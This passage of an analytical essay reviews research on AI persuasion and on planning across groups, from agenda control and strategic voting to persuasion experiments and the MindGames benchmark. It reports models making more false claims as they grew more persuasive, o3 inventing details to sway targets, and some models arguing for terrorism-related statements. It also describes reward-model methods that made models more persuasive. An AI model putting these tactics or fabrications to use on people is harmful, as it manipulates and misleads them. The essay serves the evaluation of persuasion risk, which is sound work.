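Strategic voters would look ahead and see that A would beat B in the second vote, while C would beat A. If B wins the first vote, the final result will therefore be A, and if C wins it, the final result will be C. The second bloc likes B best but prefers C to A, so it votes for C in the first vote. C wins that vote and then beats A, leaving the chair with the option the first bloc likes least.

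| First vote | Option held back | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

A chair who wants A therefore needs a different order when voters are strategic, with A against C in the first vote. To choose between the two orders, the chair has to judge how the voters think, so theory of mind matters even when the chair persuades nobody.

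The political scientist William Riker called this kind of manoeuvre heresthetic. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984), he distinguishes rhetoric, which converts people by argument, from heresthetic, which means "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly". *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), his book of case studies, includes chapters on trading votes, camouflaging a gerrymander and winning a roll call by not voting. In *Heresthetic and Rhetoric in the Spatial Model* (1990), he describes a theorem by Richard McKelvey in which whoever controls the agenda moves a series of motions towards their own goal without changing the voters' preferences.

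The longest example in Riker's 1984 paper is how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 chose the method of electing the American president. Early in the Convention, the states voted 8–2 to let the national legislature choose the president. By September they had voted 8–2 against this, with one state divided, and adopted the electoral college 9–2. The opponents of legislative election, led by Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, wanted a president independent of the legislature. Many of them would have preferred a popular vote, but Riker estimates that at most 14 to 20 of the 42 delegates then present approved of one.

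Opponents of legislative election used both rhetoric and procedure. They said repeatedly that it would lead to "cabal and corruption". On 17 July, after a motion to let presidents serve more than once had passed, James McClurg of Virginia moved, with Morris's support, that presidents should serve during "good behavior", in effect for life. The motion failed by four states to six. James Madison noted that only three or four delegates really favoured it, yet at least ten must have voted for it. Riker concludes that the other delegates who voted for it wanted to make legislative election look as if it required either a single term or something close to a monarchy.

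Morris's side then allied with the small states to pass a plan for electors, but lost it again when delegates from distant states complained about the cost of sending electors to the capital. Morris's side got another chance in August because of a mistake by John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favoured legislative election. He proposed that the two houses vote together, which would weaken the small states. His motion passed, but it revealed a voting cycle. Legislative election by separate houses had beaten electors, a joint vote now beat separate houses, and electors tied with a joint vote. The delegates treated this as a deadlock and sent the matter to a committee.

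The committee's plan gave something to almost everyone. Electors would meet in their own states, which saved distant states the journey, and state legislatures could allow a popular vote. Small states got extra weight among the electors and an equal vote in the Senate, which would choose if no candidate won a majority. The Convention later gave that choice to the House, still with one vote per state. Supporters didn't have to agree about how the plan would work. Some expected the electors to settle most elections, while others thought the Senate might decide "nineteen times out of twenty".

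The story shows that a group's decision can depend on more than argument, but it is weaker evidence that persuasion and planning across a group are separate skills. Riker infers Morris's part in the July manoeuvre "without chance of verification". Morris also spoke more often than anyone else at the Convention, so the best heresthetician there may also have been one of its best persuaders. Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who had called an independent executive "the very essence of tyranny", later defended the electoral college because it made the executive independent. Riker calls this "a remarkable instance of persuasion" and attributes it to both rhetoric and heresthetic.

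Framing also makes the boundary between persuading individuals and planning across a group less clear. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who discuss how to win support for merging local councils, define heresthetic as exploiting an audience's latent attitudes to turn potential losers into winners. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) counts reframing an unpopular policy as heresthetic when it appeals to attitudes people already have. An AI can also do that in a ten-minute conversation. Controlling the order of votes is a better example of what a persuasion experiment leaves out, because a chat with one person has no votes to reorder.

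### Which promises to make and keep

The first bloc can respond to the strategic voting that spoiled the chair's plan by offering the second bloc a deal. Without one, starting with B against C ends with C winning, which the first bloc likes least. The first bloc could promise, "Vote for B now, and we'll vote for B against A afterwards." If both keep to the deal, B wins. B is the second bloc's favourite and the first bloc's second choice, so both do better than they would under C.

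But when the second vote comes, the first bloc can do even better by breaking its promise. If it votes for A, as the third bloc will, A wins. The second bloc can predict this, so it has no reason to accept the promise unless breaking it would hurt the first bloc. For example, the two blocs may have to work together next month, or other members may hear about the betrayal and refuse future deals.

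A persuader in a single conversation rarely faces this choice, because the experiment ends before anyone can discover whether a promise was sincere. Over a longer campaign, each promise limits what the persuader can promise next. A resident who offers the same committee post to two members keeps both votes only until those members speak to each other. Keeping a promise that requires a sacrifice may be worthwhile because it makes the next promise easier to believe, and scoring a single vote would not measure that benefit.

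### Whether general planning already covers this

People who think that group planning is persuasion plus general planning can reasonably say that every choice described here is ordinary problem-solving. There are only 35 ways to choose three members from a board of seven, and a short program could check them all. A planner can work out strategic voting backwards from the final vote. The greedy method for networks takes two sentences to explain. Riker similarly thought in 1961 that legislative strategy, which most writers had treated as a "mystical art", might turn out to be "a science with quite coherent rules", according to a passage quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*.

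I think this reply is right about the calculations, but it takes for granted the facts that go into them.

An organiser has to find out who is undecided and how each bloc ranks the options. Kempe and colleagues used simple rules to set the strength of each tie and did not try to infer real influence. Caillaud and Tirole assume that everyone knows each member's initial estimate. They add that a sponsor who didn't know these estimates couldn't rely on members to volunteer them, since a member who admits to being favourable may get the job of reading the report.

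A correct calculation can still produce a bad plan if the planner is wrong about such facts. A chair who assumes voters are sincere when they are strategic gets C instead of A. An organiser who mistakes two firm members for undecided ones loses 9 of the 13 percentage points that three talks could have added.

The list of options may not be fixed either. Riker notes that delegates at the Convention kept inventing and revising alternatives, and that the winning one didn't exist until they had rejected most of the others. A planner that searched only the proposals under discussion in June would have missed it.

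Finding things out and inventing options may be general abilities. Software agents do both when they investigate unfamiliar code and think of new ways to fix it. But people, unlike code, can hide their preferences. A committee member may say yes to be polite, or stay vague to get a better offer.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving an AI the same group task twice, once with every member's preferences and loyalties written out and once with them hidden. Games between AI agents would suit this test well because researchers can record who votes with whom. If the AI did well only with the facts written out, it could plan but not learn enough about the members. If it failed both times, knowing more about the members would not be enough for it to succeed.

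## What persuasion experiments measure and why AI does well in them

In a persuasion experiment, the researchers make most of the choices that an organiser would have to make. They choose whom to persuade, on what subject and when, and the persuader only decides what to say next. AI now does this better than trained experts. How much we can infer from that about its ability to plan depends on why it does better.

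### AI against paid experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 persuadees between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each persuadee discussed one of ten British policies without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to lead with information.

The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a three-week tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth back. They hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on which policies everyone would argue about. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. For each conversation, the tournament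 winners and debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive earned £7.50.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
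| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £10 per conversation | 16 hours of paid preparation in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

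For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

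The coached debaters' 4.1-point lead is measured against AI's results in that experiment alone. Measured the same way, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, not 4.6.

Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. AI's lead was larger among people who started out against the policy (8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 points at three quarters).

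### The same AI at human speed

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Over six replies, that is roughly 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

To find out whether this explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down some of the AI persuaders, which then waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote 55 words on average. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

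The restriction changed both length and speed, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The researchers think the amount of information matters, and they cite persuadees' ratings of their partners as further evidence. The restriction lowered the AI's ratings most for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human.

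The other evidence comes from counting fact-checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. For the same number of claims, the difference in persuasive effect between people and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

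Even the slowed AI moved people by nearly ten points, about twice as far as random laypeople did, and it matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks. AI seems to outperform ordinary people both because it writes as persuasively as an expert, word for word, and because it writes much more. It beats the experts only because it writes more.

It is unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply make the case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that someone who hears many arguments is more likely to hear one that suits them. This last explanation matters most for planning, because it would mean that a persuader can offer more arguments instead of learning about the person. A resident who doesn't know whether a neighbour worries about barking, mess or allergies can address all three in one long message.

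Human persuaders gained little by trying to adapt to their partner. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. The task did not test whether a persuader can do better by working out what somebody knows and wants, because it hid no information that a persuader needed.

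### From opinions to donations

Changing what people do can require a different approach from changing what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore changed the AI's instructions for their fourth experiment, on donations to Save the Children, telling it to explain what an individual donation achieves.

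Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more of their £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the neutral group. Most of the gain came from larger gifts, although the AI also persuaded more people to give something.

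This extends AI's lead from changing opinions to prompting a real, if small, action. It doesn't show that the AI could have worked out the right approach itself, because the researchers chose the approach based on earlier experiments. An organiser has to notice without help that the arguments that win agreement differ from those that get people to turn up.

The effects also faded. Among those who answered the follow-up survey, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

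Hackenburg and colleagues note several limits on how far their results generalise. Like Tadepalli, they point out that their persuadees had chosen to take part. Everyone talked to a stranger by text, and a trusted friend or someone in the same room might be more persuasive. They didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which may have slowed people who would normally use prepared answers. The lack of negotiators and politicians is the most important gap here, because their work comes closest to planning across a group.

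### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The instruction to lead with information came from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by AISI and several universities. This study, the one with 19 models that Simon described, compared ways a developer or campaign might make a model more persuasive. It had 76,977 participants, and the conversations covered 707 political issues.

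As Simon noted, post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in computing power for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about equal in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

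The researchers also did their own post-training. Training two open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Adding a reward model worked better. They trained this second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the persuadee's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 and made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

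Such a gain need not improve planning. The reward model is separate from the persuader and picks among its drafts, so the persuader itself learns nothing. The reward model has learned which reply works best at a given point in a conversation with one person.

Tailoring the conversation to the person being persuaded added only 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5. The researchers gave models the person's initial attitude and their reasons for it, and also trained models on this information along with details such as age and party. No method added more than one point.

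The choice of strategy made a bigger difference. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out and listens without judging. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Because these comparisons measure how well AI carried out each strategy, they don't show how well the strategies work for human persuaders.

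Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims when it was told to lead with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

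Newer models may be able to make more claims without becoming less accurate. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the levers study, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. However, this result comes from one model in one experiment.

False claims hardly hurt a persuader in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with whether the person they were talking to felt lied to (r = 0.05). A committee has a month to check such claims, and its members can compare what they heard.

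### Why studies disagree

AI's lead is recent and depends on the format. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. On average, the models did better by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

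The search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it included was Claude Sonnet 3.7. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people also read only a single text, usually of fewer than 200 words, which left the AI little room to supply more information than a human writer. The results are therefore consistent with AI writing about as persuasively as people and gaining its lead by supplying more information.

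Hölbling and colleagues found that conversations favoured AI more than single messages did, after adjusting for the model and the topic. But this finding deserves little weight, because they estimated five effects from 12 results and the same calculation put GPT-3 models ahead of GPT-4 models.

In one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), AI was already more persuasive than people. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a persuader in a chat window argued for one of two answers to each question. The quiz takers and the human persuaders both had money at stake. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than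 for a right one (88.6% against 85.1%).

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won by sounding more certain. But in the later debating experiments, AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, and controlling for such language didn't reduce its lead, so different models may win in different ways.

A comparison of seven newer models gives more reason to think so. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants, on raising the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The experiments measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side.

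On tuition, the four models in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted less than a minute and people could not reply to it, so this comparison is more about the method of campaigning than about persuasive skill.

The overall ranking of models was stable across the two issues, with Claude first and Grok last, and Chen and colleagues conclude that persuasive ability generalises from one issue to another. In their second experiment, the ranking was much less stable across instructions.

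| Model | Effect with a plain instruction to persuade (points) | Effect with an instruction to use information (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with one instruction and last with the other. The margins of error are wide, and Gemini and Grok are too close to separate in the right-hand column. But GPT-5 fell by a large amount, and GPT-4.1 also fell, though by less, in the first experiment. Testing whether the best persuaders are also the best planners therefore requires first deciding which instruction gives the true ranking of persuaders.

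To see what GPT-5 was doing differently, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition or attending a council meeting. Conversations with more of this showed larger changes of opinion, while those with more sources and numbers did not. The models chose their own strategies, so they may only have suggested action to people who were already changing their minds. Still, the results show that the best approach for one model isn't the best for all, and that GPT-5 did better when left to choose its own strategy.

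### When the persuadee is another AI

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and would be unethical on dangerous subjects. Many tests therefore use another language model as the persuadee. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), two models talk for several turns and the persuadee reports how much it agrees with a claim. Swapping the roles gives each model two scores, one for how well it persuades and one for how easily it is persuaded.

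GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally good at persuading, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. A high score for persuading therefore doesn't mean that a model will resist persuasion by others, which an organiser also has to do.

Tests like this are only as reliable as the model's imitation of a real persuadee. Bozdag and colleagues found that their results agreed with human judgements, but others have found large differences between simulated and real persuadees. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models and people agreed only slightly better than chance about which arguments change minds. Models gave too much weight to credentials and formatting, and too little to emotion and new ideas.

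*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared people simulated by six models with 391 real people in Britain who had read Reddit comments. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real people, but by smaller amounts, and the models could not rank the comments by how convincing they were.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated persuadee that updates an explicit record of its beliefs after each message, using the rules of probability. This persuadee scored 81 for resemblance to people, about the same as a human comparison (80) and higher than ordinary simulated persuadees (64).

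These failures also bear more directly on planning, because choosing which argument to take to the treasurer means predicting how the treasurer will react, and models in these studies predicted reactions badly. A model can still persuade well without such predictions if it has room to offer every argument at once. The evidence is indirect, though, because role-playing a stranger from a short profile is harder than predicting the reaction of someone whose messages you have been reading.

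### Willingness and ability

A model can also score badly because it refuses to try. The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether models try to persuade, not whether they succeed. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 statements, from harmless opinions to terrorism and violence, in conversation with a simulated person who disagreed. Another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and its judgments matched those of human judges 84% of the time.

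Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to argue for clearly harmful ones in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

When Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026, they found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, 2026). Gemini's rate fell to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer. These results don't show which model would be best at persuading if it tried.

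Most persuasion tests mix the two. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 models on nine automated tests, scoring a refusal as zero. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 was first on two and last on another. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, and random error is unlikely to explain why it was so low. Refusals, mostly in tests of manipulation, reduced the agreement by about a quarter.

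This limits how well any one test could predict planning. Suppose the eight tests have only one ability in common and measure it equally well. A correlation of 0.25 between tests then implies a correlation of 0.5 between each test and that ability (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Even if planning depended on nothing else, one persuasion test would account for only a quarter of the variation in planning between models. The average of all eight would account for (8 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.25), or about 73%. Forecasters using persuasion scores would therefore do better to combine several.

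They should also check which tests the average includes. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that scores on most tests of honest persuasion correlated with general capability, while scores on two of the three reliable manipulation tests did not. Honest persuasion scores may therefore add little to a forecast that already uses general capability. Manipulation scores may reflect a company's safety training more than its model's social skill.

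### What this implies for planning

An advantage in the amount of information does not obviously help with deciding whom to approach or when, but it can make that decision less important. An AI that could talk to all seven members of the school board would have the same 50% chance of success as an organiser who picked out the three undecided ones, because it would lose nothing by also talking to the firm members.

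That only works when extra talks do no harm and their order doesn't matter. The order did matter with the head teacher and the bursar, and a more persuasive organiser could do worse by making the head too keen. An organiser also can't put an item on the agenda just by holding more talks, and a chair can't learn that way whether voters will look ahead.

So the experiments give little support to the claim that AI's lead in persuasion will carry over to planning, but they are also no evidence that it won't. The persuaders could not choose whom to persuade and never dealt with two people whose decisions affected each other, so an AI with excellent judgement about groups would have had no way to show it.

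Researchers could start to test this by giving the slowed AI and the coached debaters the same small committee to persuade, letting each side choose whom to talk to and in what order, and counting the votes at the end. Because the two were equally persuasive in single conversations, a consistent lead for either side would probably come from those choices.

Such an experiment would also need to last long enough for people to learn whom to trust. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, each persuader argued for right answers on some questions and wrong ones on others. Quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude as the questions went on, but this didn't happen with human persuaders. The AI lost some of its advantage within ten questions, and an organiser may need the same five people for a month.

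## Whether persuading someone requires a plan built on what they know and want

MindGames, the persuasion game of Moore and colleagues, tests planning theory of mind because winning takes a few facts chosen to suit what the listener already knows and wants. Piling up facts works well when none of them hurts the persuader's case, but some of the facts in MindGames do. Against a fully rational listener, a persuader who discloses everything will lose, and so will one who talks only about the proposal they favour.

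### How MindGames works

In the game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals concern large language models, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged three attributes: safety and control, the speed of development, and public trust. The persuader sees all nine of these facts, but the target sees only five. The target also has values, and might, for example, like fast development, dislike public trust and not care about safety. The conversation lasts eight turns, and each message can have at most 300 characters.

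In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target initially prefers C. The target likes faster development, safety and control, and public trust. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety and control, or that B both speeds up development and raises public trust.

To see which of these four facts to disclose, suppose the target counts each improvement as 1 and each worsening as −1. Suppose also that the five facts it already has add up to 1 for C and 0 for the other two proposals.

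| What the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie, so it keeps its first choice) |
| C reduces safety and control | 0 | 0 | 0 | C (a tie again) |
| Both of these facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to praise A, criticise C and keep quiet about B. Another target would require different facts, so no single pitch works in every game. The researchers used a random sample of 100 games from the thousands that a computer program generated with this structure.

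The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can read what the target knows and values, and can win with one well-chosen message. In the hidden version, the persuader has to learn this by asking, work out which two facts to disclose, and disclose only those.

Guessing rarely works. The persuader must disclose two of the nine facts and avoid another two, while the other five have no effect. Someone who names *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]. The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. The probability of winning is highest at *n* = 6, where it is about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5%.

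### A target that only facts can move

In the first experiment, the target was a bot. It answers truthfully when asked what it knows or values, volunteers nothing, and believes whatever the persuader discloses. It then picks the proposal with the highest total, so charm and framing have no effect. The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Moore and colleagues compared about 200 of o3's games in each version with games that 124 people had played for an earlier paper.

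When the target's knowledge and values were revealed, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When they were hidden, people won 29% and o3 won 6%, about what it would have achieved by naming facts at random. Both differences between o3 and people are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

People asked an average of 6.1 questions in each hidden game and disclosed 2.5 facts, close to the two that a win requires. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, and it often asked its questions too late. In one transcript, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and building public trust, both of which its target disliked. It repeated this case twice before asking, in its fourth message, how the target valued these effects. It then argued that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, so the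 bot had nothing to respond to. One person who won a hidden game began by asking what the target was choosing and what it liked, then made two comparisons, and the target agreed.

The earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, shows the same difference turn by turn. In its first message, o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model, disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, while people disclosed 0.5. People had won no hidden games after one message, about 20% after three and 29% after eight. The AI models won about as often after one message as after eight.

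People did no better in the revealed version, where they could see what the target knew and wanted, than in the hidden version, where they had to ask. Some won every game and others won none. Players have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions. o3 may therefore have beaten people in the revealed version partly because it kept better track of the information. If so, the hidden version is more telling, because people beat o3 there despite being worse at part of the task.

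### People as targets

A bot like this is an unusual listener, so Moore and colleagues replaced it with people. In the second experiment, they gave each target a set of values to act on and paid them a dollar whenever they chose the proposal that best served those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows the share of games each persuader won. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if o3 and people were equally good.

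| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 | People | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | < 0.001 |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | < 0.001 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.10 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 0.005 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.58 |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 0.013 |

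Against human targets, o3 was significantly ahead in both revealed versions. Its leads in the hidden versions could be due to chance, but it no longer trailed by a wide margin, as it had against the bot.

It didn't close that gap by asking more questions. The next table shows the average numbers of questions about the target's knowledge or values and of facts disclosed in each game.

| Target | Knowledge and values | Questions: o3 | Questions: people | Facts: o3 | Facts: people |
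|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Bot | Revealed | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

With human targets, o3 asked fewer questions when it needed the answers than when it already had them. Yet it won about half of the hidden games with assigned values.

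To see how, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned values, it would have sided with the persuader only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Almost all of the persuaders' actual wins in those games came from something the bot doesn't respond to.

Some came from ties, when two proposals looked equally good. The bot kept its first choice, but a person could switch to oblige the persuader. Human targets also volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't have to ask. And persuaders could change what a fact seemed to mean. In a game about school lunches, a target liked one proposal because it gave pupils more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to waste food, and the target changed their mind. In a game about ocean energy, o3 described slow turbines and a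 share of revenue set aside for restoring reefs. o3 invented these details, as the game states only whether each proposal raises or lowers an attribute.

Targets with assigned values made choices no worse than the bot would have made with the same information. But they rarely found the proposal best for them, and their bonuses averaged nine cents.

MindGames gives little support to Moore and colleagues' suggestion that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, though this would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI's lead over experts comes from supplying more information. Moore and colleagues found no clear link between the number of different facts a persuader disclosed and winning. Longer messages were associated with less success when values were assigned. But o3's messages were more than twice as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length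 from the effect of who was writing. The game also has only nine facts, which leaves little room to win by supplying more of them.

The human persuaders also asked few questions once their targets were human, and with assigned values they won about as often in the hidden version (34%) as in the revealed one (35%). So neither people nor AI seem to need a detailed plan to persuade an ordinary cooperative person. Such a plan could still help, since o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could read what targets actually valued.

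### How far to trust the comparison

That jump is one of the study's least certain results because it rests on 23 hidden games and 18 revealed ones, and the 94% is 17 of those 18. Each target played up to five games, so the games may come from only a few people.

The samples are small because Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, wasn't the best one given their values and information. Such a target had probably misread the facts or, in the third experiment, didn't hold the values inferred from their survey answers. The rule removed 182 of 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of 370 with people's own values. It removed 78% of o3's revealed games in the third experiment.

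Including these games changes some of the results. The improvement o3 gets from seeing people's real values is no longer significant (p = 0.13), while its lead over human persuaders in the hidden version of the same experiment becomes significant (p = 0.007). Its leads in the revealed versions remain significant, although the lead in the version with people's own values is not quite significant (p = 0.051) when the games are excluded and the test is corrected for the number of hypotheses. With or without these games, o3 persuaded people at least as well as ordinary human persuaders did, but it is much less clear how much it gained from knowing what the people it was persuading knew and wanted.

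The result with the bot has larger samples, but critics can object that the bot is unnaturally unhelpful. Moore and colleagues accept that it may disadvantage a persuader who relies on conversational cues, and language models learn mostly from conversations in which people cooperate. However, the human persuaders faced the same bot. It is also easier to deal with than a committee member in one respect, because it answers every direct question fully and truthfully, which the treasurer might not do.

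The bot's errors in reading messages are a smaller worry. It relied on GPT-4o to recognise questions and disclosures, and in a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something. Such misses would have made persuaders win less often, but they can't explain the gap between 6% and 65%, because the bot read messages the same way in both versions.

The reason o3 failed is harder to identify. Moore and colleagues think that people have a causal model of the target, in which beliefs and desires produce choices, while o3 matches familiar situations with familiar arguments. They concede that o3 might instead be limited in planning over several steps, in working memory, or in keeping track of who knows what. Its success in the revealed version rules out the explanation that it couldn't work out how a given target would respond to a given fact.

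### Not asking, and not using the answers

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* reports several small changes to the hidden version, tested only on AI persuaders, that help show what goes wrong. Hinting that it might help to ask about the target's preferences did not improve their results. Showing o1-preview a complete example of a well-played game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact raised the rate to 80%, about as high as when it was told what the target knew and wanted.

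Each variant had only 20 games, but the improvements are large. o1-preview could evidently use the answers once it had them. It did not usually ask questions first, but a rule about the format of its messages was enough to make it do so.

GPT-4o and the Llama models, which are weaker, also asked more in these variants, in some cases in every game, but won no more often. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only when it had to choose between asking and disclosing.

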